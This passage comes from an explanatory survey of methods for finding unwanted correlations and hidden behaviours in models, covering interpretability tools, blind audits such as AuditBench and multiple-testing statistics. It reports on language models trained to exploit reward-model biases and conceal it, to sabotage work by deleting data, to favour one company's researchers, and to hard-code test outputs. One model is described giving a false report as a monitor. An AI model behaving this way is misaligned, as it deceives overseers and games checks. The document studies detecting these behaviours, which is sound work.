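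Individual descriptions are unreliable. They often make false claims about the text the model has just read, such as mentioning a Korean king who does not appear in it, and more training did not make these errors less frequent. Descriptions are right more often about general themes than about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are right more often than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. They also note that the model that writes the descriptions could infer things that the activity does not contain. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

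### Dictionaries depend on their training data

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a model's activity on a particular set of texts, and those features may not suit other texts. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders for the same model on different data. A feature for refusing requests, identified from chats, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related gap when auditing a model with a planted behaviour. A dictionary trained on generic text had features for the model's separate habits but not for the idea that connected them.

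One response is to train the dictionary on text from the area of interest. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) does this for rare concepts, and applies its specialised dictionaries to the biographies dataset that Marks and colleagues used. But a designer who trained a dictionary only on biographies of male professors and female nurses could end up with a single feature for "female nurse", and switching it off would remove some information about profession as well as gender. To separate the two, the designer has to train the dictionary on texts in which gender and profession vary independently. These texts are easier to get than the contrary examples in a test of outputs because they do not need labels, but someone still has to make sure the collection includes them.

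### Plausible features in untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported areas of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The scan produced so many measurements that some matched the emotions by chance, and the analysis did not correct for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for inspecting neural networks produce similar results. It cites studies in which heat maps still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights, and in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in untrained language models.

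The paper's own demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights. A search of the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews found several patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive and passed the usual test of statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

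Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the chance correlations, but the classifier might still succeed. Even a random network produces different activity for different words, so a classifier can learn which activity goes with "wonderful" and which with "dull". The activity does contain this information, but it comes from the words, not from anything the network has learned.

A proposed safeguard against false discoveries is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare the results. Suppose a classifier reads sentiment from a trained network's activity with 85% accuracy, and from 19 randomised copies with 66% to 74%. Training appears to add 35 points over guessing (50%), but only 11 over the best random copy. If training made no difference, the trained network would score highest of the 20 only one time in 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*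 reports that a test of this kind eliminated some false discoveries and made others look much smaller. It also recommends that researchers state in advance which question an explanation should answer, and report how uncertain the answer is.

This criticism is most serious for results that rest on a plausible label, and less so for SHIFT and the peafowl test, where researchers altered something and the model's answers changed. But interventions can also mislead, because large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. When a designer switches off one feature, another may take over, so seeing no change does not prove that the model ignores the cue. Different explanations may also pass the same intervention test, which matters to anyone who wants to repair the mechanism and not just detect that the model relies on the cue.

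Comparing a model with a fully randomised network is also a weak test, since almost any trained model differs from one. The paper suggests closer comparisons, such as with a partly trained copy or one with a single randomised block. For a fine-tuned model, a designer can train a second copy on the same task without the suspected correlation, as Betley and colleagues did when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. A feature that becomes active in both models probably results from the task rather than the correlation.

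## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviours

Marks and colleagues, like Bacha and George, knew which cue they were looking for. Researchers use blind audits to test whether a method helps investigators who don't know what to look for. One group trains a language model to behave in some unwanted way, and the investigators try to identify the behaviour.

A blind audit also lets researchers measure how well an auditor performs. When an auditor reports three problems in a commercial chatbot, nobody knows how many others the auditor missed. If researchers have planted 14 behaviours and the auditor finds five, the detection rate is 5/14, or about 36%. If they also include some models with nothing planted, they can count the false alarms.

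Some planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, hardly depend on the input. Others are unwanted correlations with a specific cue, such as praising a piece of work because of its author's employer.

### Chocolate in the onion soup

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A language model may learn to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which are networks that produce the reward signal in place of human judges. The researchers planted this behaviour by training a model on documents describing 52 such biases, then training it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so.

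*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples from the list. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place, and to Python code with variable names written likeThis instead of the usual like_this. They supposedly give lower scores to answers to health questions that tell the user to see a doctor. A model that exploits these biases might put chocolate in French onion soup, or suggest home remedies to someone who is vomiting blood.

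The chocolate was only a symptom of the model's hidden objective, which was to produce whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. The same objective explains the variable names and the missing doctor. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One source of evidence was a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary of internal features that SHIFT uses. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the teams as identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active.

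The model also revealed information about its biases when it was not writing as an assistant. When Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of an answer, 1.2% of the samples contained such information. When they had it continue a third-person text about the assistant, 11.4% did. Even the lower rate is useful to an investigator who can draw many samples, because 100 samples have about a 70% chance of including at least one that mentions the biases.

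Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Their version even exploited biases it had read about but never practised, so it seems to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. But neither way of sampling revealed anything about the biases, so the same planted objective was harder to find than before. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers did find one feature that was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, wrote an unnecessary decimal point or urged the user to vote. This strongly suggests that these habits have a common cause. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its label would not have led anyone to reward models. The replication involved no blind investigators, and the researchers are unsure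 whether the feature would have helped a team.

Real reward models also have odd biases, like the planted ones. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly prefers. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

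Three successes out of four is encouraging, but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. More trials would narrow the range, though people who have learned a model's planted behaviour can't audit that model again.

### An AI investigator with ten guesses

Researchers can rerun an AI investigator from scratch as often as they like. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described three such investigators, one of which uncovered seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. For AuditBench, a much larger test of the same idea, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions, for a total of 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model, either weakly or strongly, not to admit to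 its behaviour.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can talk to the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool, so each percentage in the table summarises 56 × 16 = 896 investigations.

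| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer someone else began, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the investigator writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
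| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools include an extra language model that writes 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and returns all the results. Without it, the same prompting methods did no better than ordinary chat. With 896 runs, chance alone could move each figure by about three percentage points, which is enough to explain the difference between 34.5% and 35.5% but far too little to explain the jump to 58.0%. The choice of behaviours is a bigger source of uncertainty, because there are only 14 and another 14 might have given quite different figures.

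The scoring is also generous. A run counts as a success if at least one of its ten guesses is right, and a designer would still have to find out which one. The investigator also knows there is something to find. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

### Flattery and favouritism

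Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator reliably identified three of the behaviours, namely constant flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. A model with any of these will show it in almost any conversation.

A conditional behaviour is much harder to find. One of the models with planted behaviours gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An investigator who never claimed to work for Anthropic could submit a hundred flawed research plans and get sensible criticism of each one. The designer who tests CVs with different names faces the same problem if the program is responding to mentions of softball.

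The investigator rarely found this favouritism through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. The tool that makes the model write the user's messages did help. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tried users from different companies and saw the difference in treatment. The tool had revealed the cue, which someone has to guess in most checks on outputs. Among the models with the weaker training against admissions, the investigator succeeded with this tool in 15 of 16 runs on the version that learned from documents and 14 of 16 on the version that learned from conversations.

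Internal features helped the investigator find another conditional behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation that appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator began asking about policy. But two of the tools that only vary the prompts did better, with 15 successes each, as did an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity), with 14.

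### The training method affects the score

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the hardest group had learned them from conversations rather than documents and had stronger training against admitting them.

The best tool was successful mainly on the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the weaker training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall figure was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the other half of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool's format matches how the document-trained models were trained. The tool makes a model continue plain text, and these models had been trained on 40,000 documents about each behaviour, so they may simply have been reproducing that text. A developer whose model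 has acquired an unwanted behaviour by accident is unlikely to have trained it on a description of that behaviour, so the 31% is probably a better guide for such a model than the 58%.

The usefulness of tools that use the model's internals also depended on how the model was trained. On the easiest models, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against admitting their planted behaviours, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. In the hardest group of models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best was only 2.1 points better.

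### Why the right evidence often failed to help

An extra tool can make an investigator perform worse, even though the investigator is free to ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues compared what the tools returned with what the investigator did next, and found that useful evidence was often available in runs that failed.

When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the plain-text tool, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new. This is why the automatic prompts helped so much.

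Misleading evidence was a more serious problem. Changing a model's activity to make it more honest often led it to confess to faults it didn't have. The investigator noticed that the altered answers differed from the normal ones and spent its budget on the false confessions. Petri's preset scenarios are largely about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. As a result, they detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but excessive concern for animals in only 37, compared with 60.

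In other runs the investigator had good evidence but still did not form the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on programming problems that have no solution. If a user asks for a program that must pass three tests, the model writes one that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected outputs, then presents it as a complete solution. An investigator can see this happen only by setting an impossible problem and supplying the tests. The investigator saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is very close to the answer. It responded with general questions about puzzles and code, which the model could answer honestly.

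Anyone who already knows about the cheating will recognise the feature about programming contests as a clue, but an investigator who doesn't know has to consider everything else it could mean, most of it innocent. The same happened with a model that becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

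Sheshadri and colleagues tried out their tools quickly with a classifier that knew the planted behaviour and judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. A tool can do well on that test and fail in an audit, because recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than working out the answer. They expect the gap between test and audit results may narrow as AI investigators become more capable, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might well have thought to set an impossible problem.

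### Three saboteurs and two sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person audit five models. Starting from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they trained three of the models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, while mostly behaving normally for other users. They did not train these models to conceal the sabotage. The other two models had no sabotage training. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models.

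He classified all five correctly. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and picked them at random would have succeeded one time in ten, so a single game is only moderate evidence of skill. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. He gave each of the two sound models a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur, but not zero, because both had done some worrying things. One had given a false and misleading report when acting as a monitor.

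Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the program lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest average 3. The overall average is only 3.06, but a person who reads the 50 highest-scoring conversations will see all 20. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs in essentially this way.

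How clearly the saboteurs stood out also depended on which models they were compared with. The two sound models behaved worse in general than Anthropic's released Claude models, and the two subtler saboteurs did not stand out beside them. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have been obvious from their scores alone if compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

### Biases about patients

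The planted behaviours closest to the pneumonia models are in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions in the style of medical exams so that one detail about the patient, the cue, changed the answer. One set of models chose rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis when the patient was a woman. Another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose a low dose for Asian patients. The training also included questions without the cue, to which the model had to give the original answer.

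An AI investigator then audited 163 of these models. It started with ten of each model's answers to questions that contained the cue, then had 15 turns to question the model further. Another language model scored the investigator's conclusion from 1 to 5. The investigator was best at finding the bias about race, followed by gender and then age.

Much of the difference came from what the models wrote about their own reasoning. The training had affected only the final choice of answer, so when the investigator asked a model to think step by step, its reasoning was still largely that of the original Llama. Some models cited the patient's race or gender as a reason, and others gave the biased answer without mentioning it. The share of biased answers that cited race or gender as a reason correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that used conversation alone.

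That is a problem for auditors looking for a bias that the model does not state. Tools that examine the model's internals should be most useful for finding such biases, but the results were mixed. All three of these tools helped with race, the easiest bias to find, but changing the model's activity to make it more honest lowered the score for age, the hardest, by 0.21. These audits were also easier than a real one because they began with ten examples of the bias at work, which a hospital checking a new model would not have.

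### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted behaviour usually comes from short, concentrated extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour the model learns gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own models, and add that their main results come from a single base model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of language models, likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help in such audits would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

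Szablewski and colleagues directly tested how the way a habit is trained into a model affects whether it can be identified from the model's internals. They planted three harmless habits in small language models of about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation is about the military. They planted each habit in seven ways, adjusting the training so that the habit appeared about equally often in each version. Although the versions behaved alike, the results differed widely. An identification method that worked well on one version could fail on another, and the ranking of the versions by how easily the habit could be identified changed from habit to habit.

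The most realistic of the seven ways to plant the habit was to build it into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. These versions were usually the hardest or second hardest to read, both with activation oracles and with a method that amplifies the changes in a model's activity. Habits were even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of cases for these models, compared with 41.1% for the models trained directly.

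Both results suggest that audits of planted faults overestimate how easily natural ones can be found. Mixing ordinary data into the extra training is a simple remedy, but it did not reliably make the habit harder to find. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing largely removed the traces, so the effect seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

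Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They give a model a little training on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the algorithm adjust only a small, random share *p* of the trainable parameters. Their hypothesis is that a model that already has the behaviour somewhere will pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with a ratio:

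R = behaviour score after training a share p / behaviour score after training all of them

If full training brings the score to 8 and training 5% of the parameters brings it to 5.1, R is about 0.64. The choice of *p* matters because no model learns anything with too few trainable parameters, and every model learns something with too many.

They applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. The model had shown no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, and earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

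This method has the advantage that the auditor does not need to know the cue. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues planted bad habits that appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten ways of prompting the models failed to distinguish them from sound ones. The limited training did distinguish them, even though its examples never mentioned the missing review. The auditor still has to suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

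After the first round of audits in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that they had not planted. It found that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. This occurred in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stronger training against admissions. The cause was a bug in the data for that training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples gave the model a user's message to imitate instead of an assistant's answer.

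The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of test answers flagged for an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. The search had also flagged other odd behaviours, but they could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further attempts. They suspect these were rare sampling accidents, but could not be sure because they had no planted answer to check against.

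## How the search grows with the size of the model

Nobody can check everything in a large language model the way a doctor can go through all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model, or a program could read all 11,060 transcripts from AuditBench. The number of possible combinations of cues grows much faster than the model does, and a designer who runs more tests gets more false alarms. Many people use a large model, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day. A person also has to review the tests' findings, which is slow.

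### Combinations of cues

A model can respond to two cues together while ignoring each one alone. For example, a pneumonia model might treat a hospital tag as a sign of disease only on X-rays from portable machines. If a designer pasted the tag onto X-rays from ordinary machines, the diagnosis wouldn't change. Comparing untagged X-rays from portable and ordinary machines wouldn't reveal the problem either. The designer would have to test the tag and the machine type together to find it.

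A model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of inputs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 50 inputs, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Doubling the inputs to 100 gives about four times as many pairs (4,950) and eight times as many triples (161,700). A million internal features would give about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take about 16,000 years. A cluster of computers that tested a million pairs a second would finish in about six days, but testing the triples at the same rate would take more than 5,000 years.

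Combinations also use up test examples. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, count the groups that a tester has to compare:

number of groups = labels × values of cue 1 × values of cue 2 × …

In one test, the model labels a person in a photograph as blonde or not blonde, and the cue is the person's gender, which makes four groups. In another, it labels a car as a city or a country type. The cues are the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are eight groups. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels would make 2,048 groups. Even a perfectly balanced test set of 10,000 pictures would then have only about five pictures in each group, which is too few to reveal most problems.

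Designers do not have to test every combination. The algorithm behind the pneumonia model kept only the ten pairs that explained most of the remaining error. Ranking pairs this way works well for common effects, but a pair of cues that changes the prediction for one patient in 10,000 explains almost none of the total error. It would rank near the bottom even if the change led to the patient's death.

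### A million tests and their false alarms

Suppose a designer tests a million internal features, of which 100 carry a harmful correlation. The test catches 80% of the harmful features and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful features flagged = 0.80 × 100 = 80

harmless features flagged = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged features (0.8%) are harmful, so the designer would have to examine about 126 flagged features to find one harmful one. The same test would work very well on a short list of suspicious features. If 50 of 100 features were harmful, it would flag 40 of them and probably no more than one harmless feature.

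The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm in the whole search below 5%, the designer flags a feature only if a harmless one would give such a strong result less than once in 20 million tests (0.05 / 1,000,000). This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses most of the harmful features. If the results follow the usual bell curve and the harmful features all have equally strong effects, the test now catches only one or two of the 100.

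A less strict remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of flags that are wrong. It sorts the results of the *m* tests by p-value, from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability that a harmless feature would give a result at least that strong. The procedure then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than k × q / m, where *q* is the share of wrong flags the designer will accept, and flags the first *k* features. The designer could also retest the flagged features on fresh examples. The table compares these options for the invented search.

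| Procedure | Harmful features found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test with a 1% false-alarm rate | 80 | 9,999 |
| Bonferroni correction | 1 or 2 | Almost none |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, accepting that half the flags are wrong | 16 | 16 |
| The 1% test, then two retests of whatever it flags | 51 | 1 |

More data also helps. With nearly four times as many examples per feature, the Bonferroni correction would again catch 80% of the harmful features. A designer with plenty of data can therefore manage chance false alarms, though examples that activate a rare feature may be hard to get.

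Corrections and retests do not remove a false alarm that has a systematic cause. If a model fails on sentences with "never" only because those sentences tend to be longer, the test will flag "never" again on every fresh sample.

### Failures too rare for a test to show

If a model fails on a request with probability *p*, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

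(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the designer would need three billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be a random sample of users' actual requests.

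Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends the same request 1,000 times, so they estimate the probability *p* that a given query produces the behaviour. They then convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Statistical theory suggests that the highest score in a sample often rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to more queries.

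In an invented example, a designer tests 1,000 queries for an unwanted behaviour. The top 1% each produce it with a probability of at least 0.0001, and the worst query does so with a probability of 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so the tenfold step from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If the next two tenfold steps do the same, −ln p falls to 5.2 and then 3.9. The designer should therefore expect the worst of 10,000 queries to produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2% of the time.

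Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

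The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and do not account for attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original sample, which is far short of a billion requests.

For unwanted correlations, the main weakness is that the probabilities have to rise smoothly. Suppose a model gives bad advice whenever a request mentions a certain product, and only then, and one request in ten million mentions it. A sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly not mention the product, so there would be no rising scores to extend. The tester also has to define the behaviour beforehand, so the method can forecast how often a known failure will happen but cannot discover a new one.

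### Thirteen hours with one image classifier

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues measured how long it takes a person to look for unwanted correlations in a large image classifier in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the layer they examined in their ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of neurons that varied most across the class's training pictures. Each combination, or component, tends to pick out a subgroup of those pictures, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.

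There are up to 2,048 components for each class, or about two million in all, so a program did most of the selection. For each class, it took the 128 components that varied most and generated an artificial picture for each one to show what activates it. It then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. For each of these, a machine-learning researcher looked at the artificial picture, five training pictures and their heat maps. One class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours.

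The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 230 classes. The network associated graffiti with freight cars and eucalyptus leaves with koalas. Along with three other ImageNet networks, it labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when there was no hummingbird, including some pictures of bees on a feeder. Hardly any of this would lower an ordinary test score, because the test pictures labelled "hummingbird" show hummingbirds.

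The researcher found 322 unwanted correlations in only thirteen hours, but looked at just 10,000 of the two million components, or about 0.5%. At the same speed, looking at all of them would take about 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Many of the discarded components probably matter little, because they vary much less between pictures, but selection can still miss important cues. In an earlier study, people checked the five most important neurons for each class. They found more spurious features overall, 630 in 357 classes, partly because the study's criteria were looser, but they missed the bird feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus.

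Language models have many more candidates to inspect. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A person who spent 4.5 seconds on each feature, as in the ImageNet study, would need about 42,500 hours to look at them all once. The dictionary also left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity unexplained. The text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026 also omit part of the activity, and someone still has to read them.

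There was some reason to hope that the parts of a larger network would at least be easier to understand, because a network with more neurons has less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. They showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

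People were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and people scored slightly lower on the newest. Training on 400 million pictures instead of one million did not make the units easier to interpret. People did much worse on new pictures that differed less in how strongly they activated the unit, so 80% overstates how well they understood the units.

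Comparing every pair of nine networks takes 36 tests, so Zimmermann and colleagues used the Holm correction to avoid chance findings. Under this correction, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/36, the next smallest at most 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Most differences between networks were not significant after the correction. The study covers single units in networks that are small by current standards, so it does not show whether the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary get easier or harder to interpret as models grow.

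### Do larger models rely on more unwanted correlations?

Larger models do not necessarily leave designers with fewer unwanted correlations to find. The strongest evidence comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where blonde men are rare, and gave the rare groups extra weight in training. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the pictures in the group where it did worst. Networks large enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average error over all pictures was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training picture.

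They attribute this to the number of examples a model has to memorise. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, the hospital tag gives the right diagnosis for 950 and the lungs for 900. A large model can fit all of them by using the tag and memorising 50 exceptions, or by using the lungs and memorising 100. If training favours the solution with less memorising, the model will use the tag. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. When tagged and untagged films of each diagnosis count equally, using the tag gives the wrong answer half the time, compared with 10% for the lungs, so the small model does better with the lungs.

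In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, large models did better than small ones once the groups were the same size. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well on the worst group as a small model trained on all of it.

Most designers do not know which groups to give extra weight, so Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of their settings. Among models first trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, moving from ResNet18 to the much deeper ResNet152 lowered the worst-group error by about 18%. Networks that started from random parameters did not improve with size. This is consistent with the results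 of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size made little difference under ordinary training, where the worst-group error was high for every model.

The earlier training may help because a model learns to recognise the cue as a class of its own. Neuhaus and colleagues note that a larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. They tested networks on real photographs that showed only the cue, and measured the probability that a network ranked a true picture of the class above a cue-only photograph. A network that ignored the cue would score close to 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 after training on ordinary ImageNet alone, and 0.910 when it was trained on the larger version first. Flagpoles and bookshops remained a problem even then. The longer version of the paper, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), reports that more accurate networks were generally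 less vulnerable.

Sarridis and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements, on 194 public models that match images with text, the largest of which has 3.6 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation of each property with overall accuracy and with accuracy in the worst group.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one cue (hair colour) | Worst group, two cues (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
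| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better with one cue, but not with two. Larger models may also have better training data, so the researchers compared versions of the same model that differed only in size. Moving to a larger version raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on the cars by 4.2. The larger version did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and in one, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4%. Because the results varied so much, the average drop of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm, but better evidence that a designer cannot count on size to help.

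The researchers also report that models trained on one carefully filtered collection reached 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the gap to the filtering alone, but they did not hold the type of model fixed in this comparison.

Other results on models of this kind are also mixed. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling true pictures of a class from misleading ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that large CLIP models still relied heavily on the background. Both findings can be true if reliance falls with size but remains high. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is also an imperfect measure of reliance. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for two CLIP models, accuracy gaps of about 10% and 6% barely changed when a program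 isolated the animal from its background, so something other than the background must explain part of them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 newer models, which answer questions about pictures, on 124 confirmed unwanted correlations, and even the best often relied on them.

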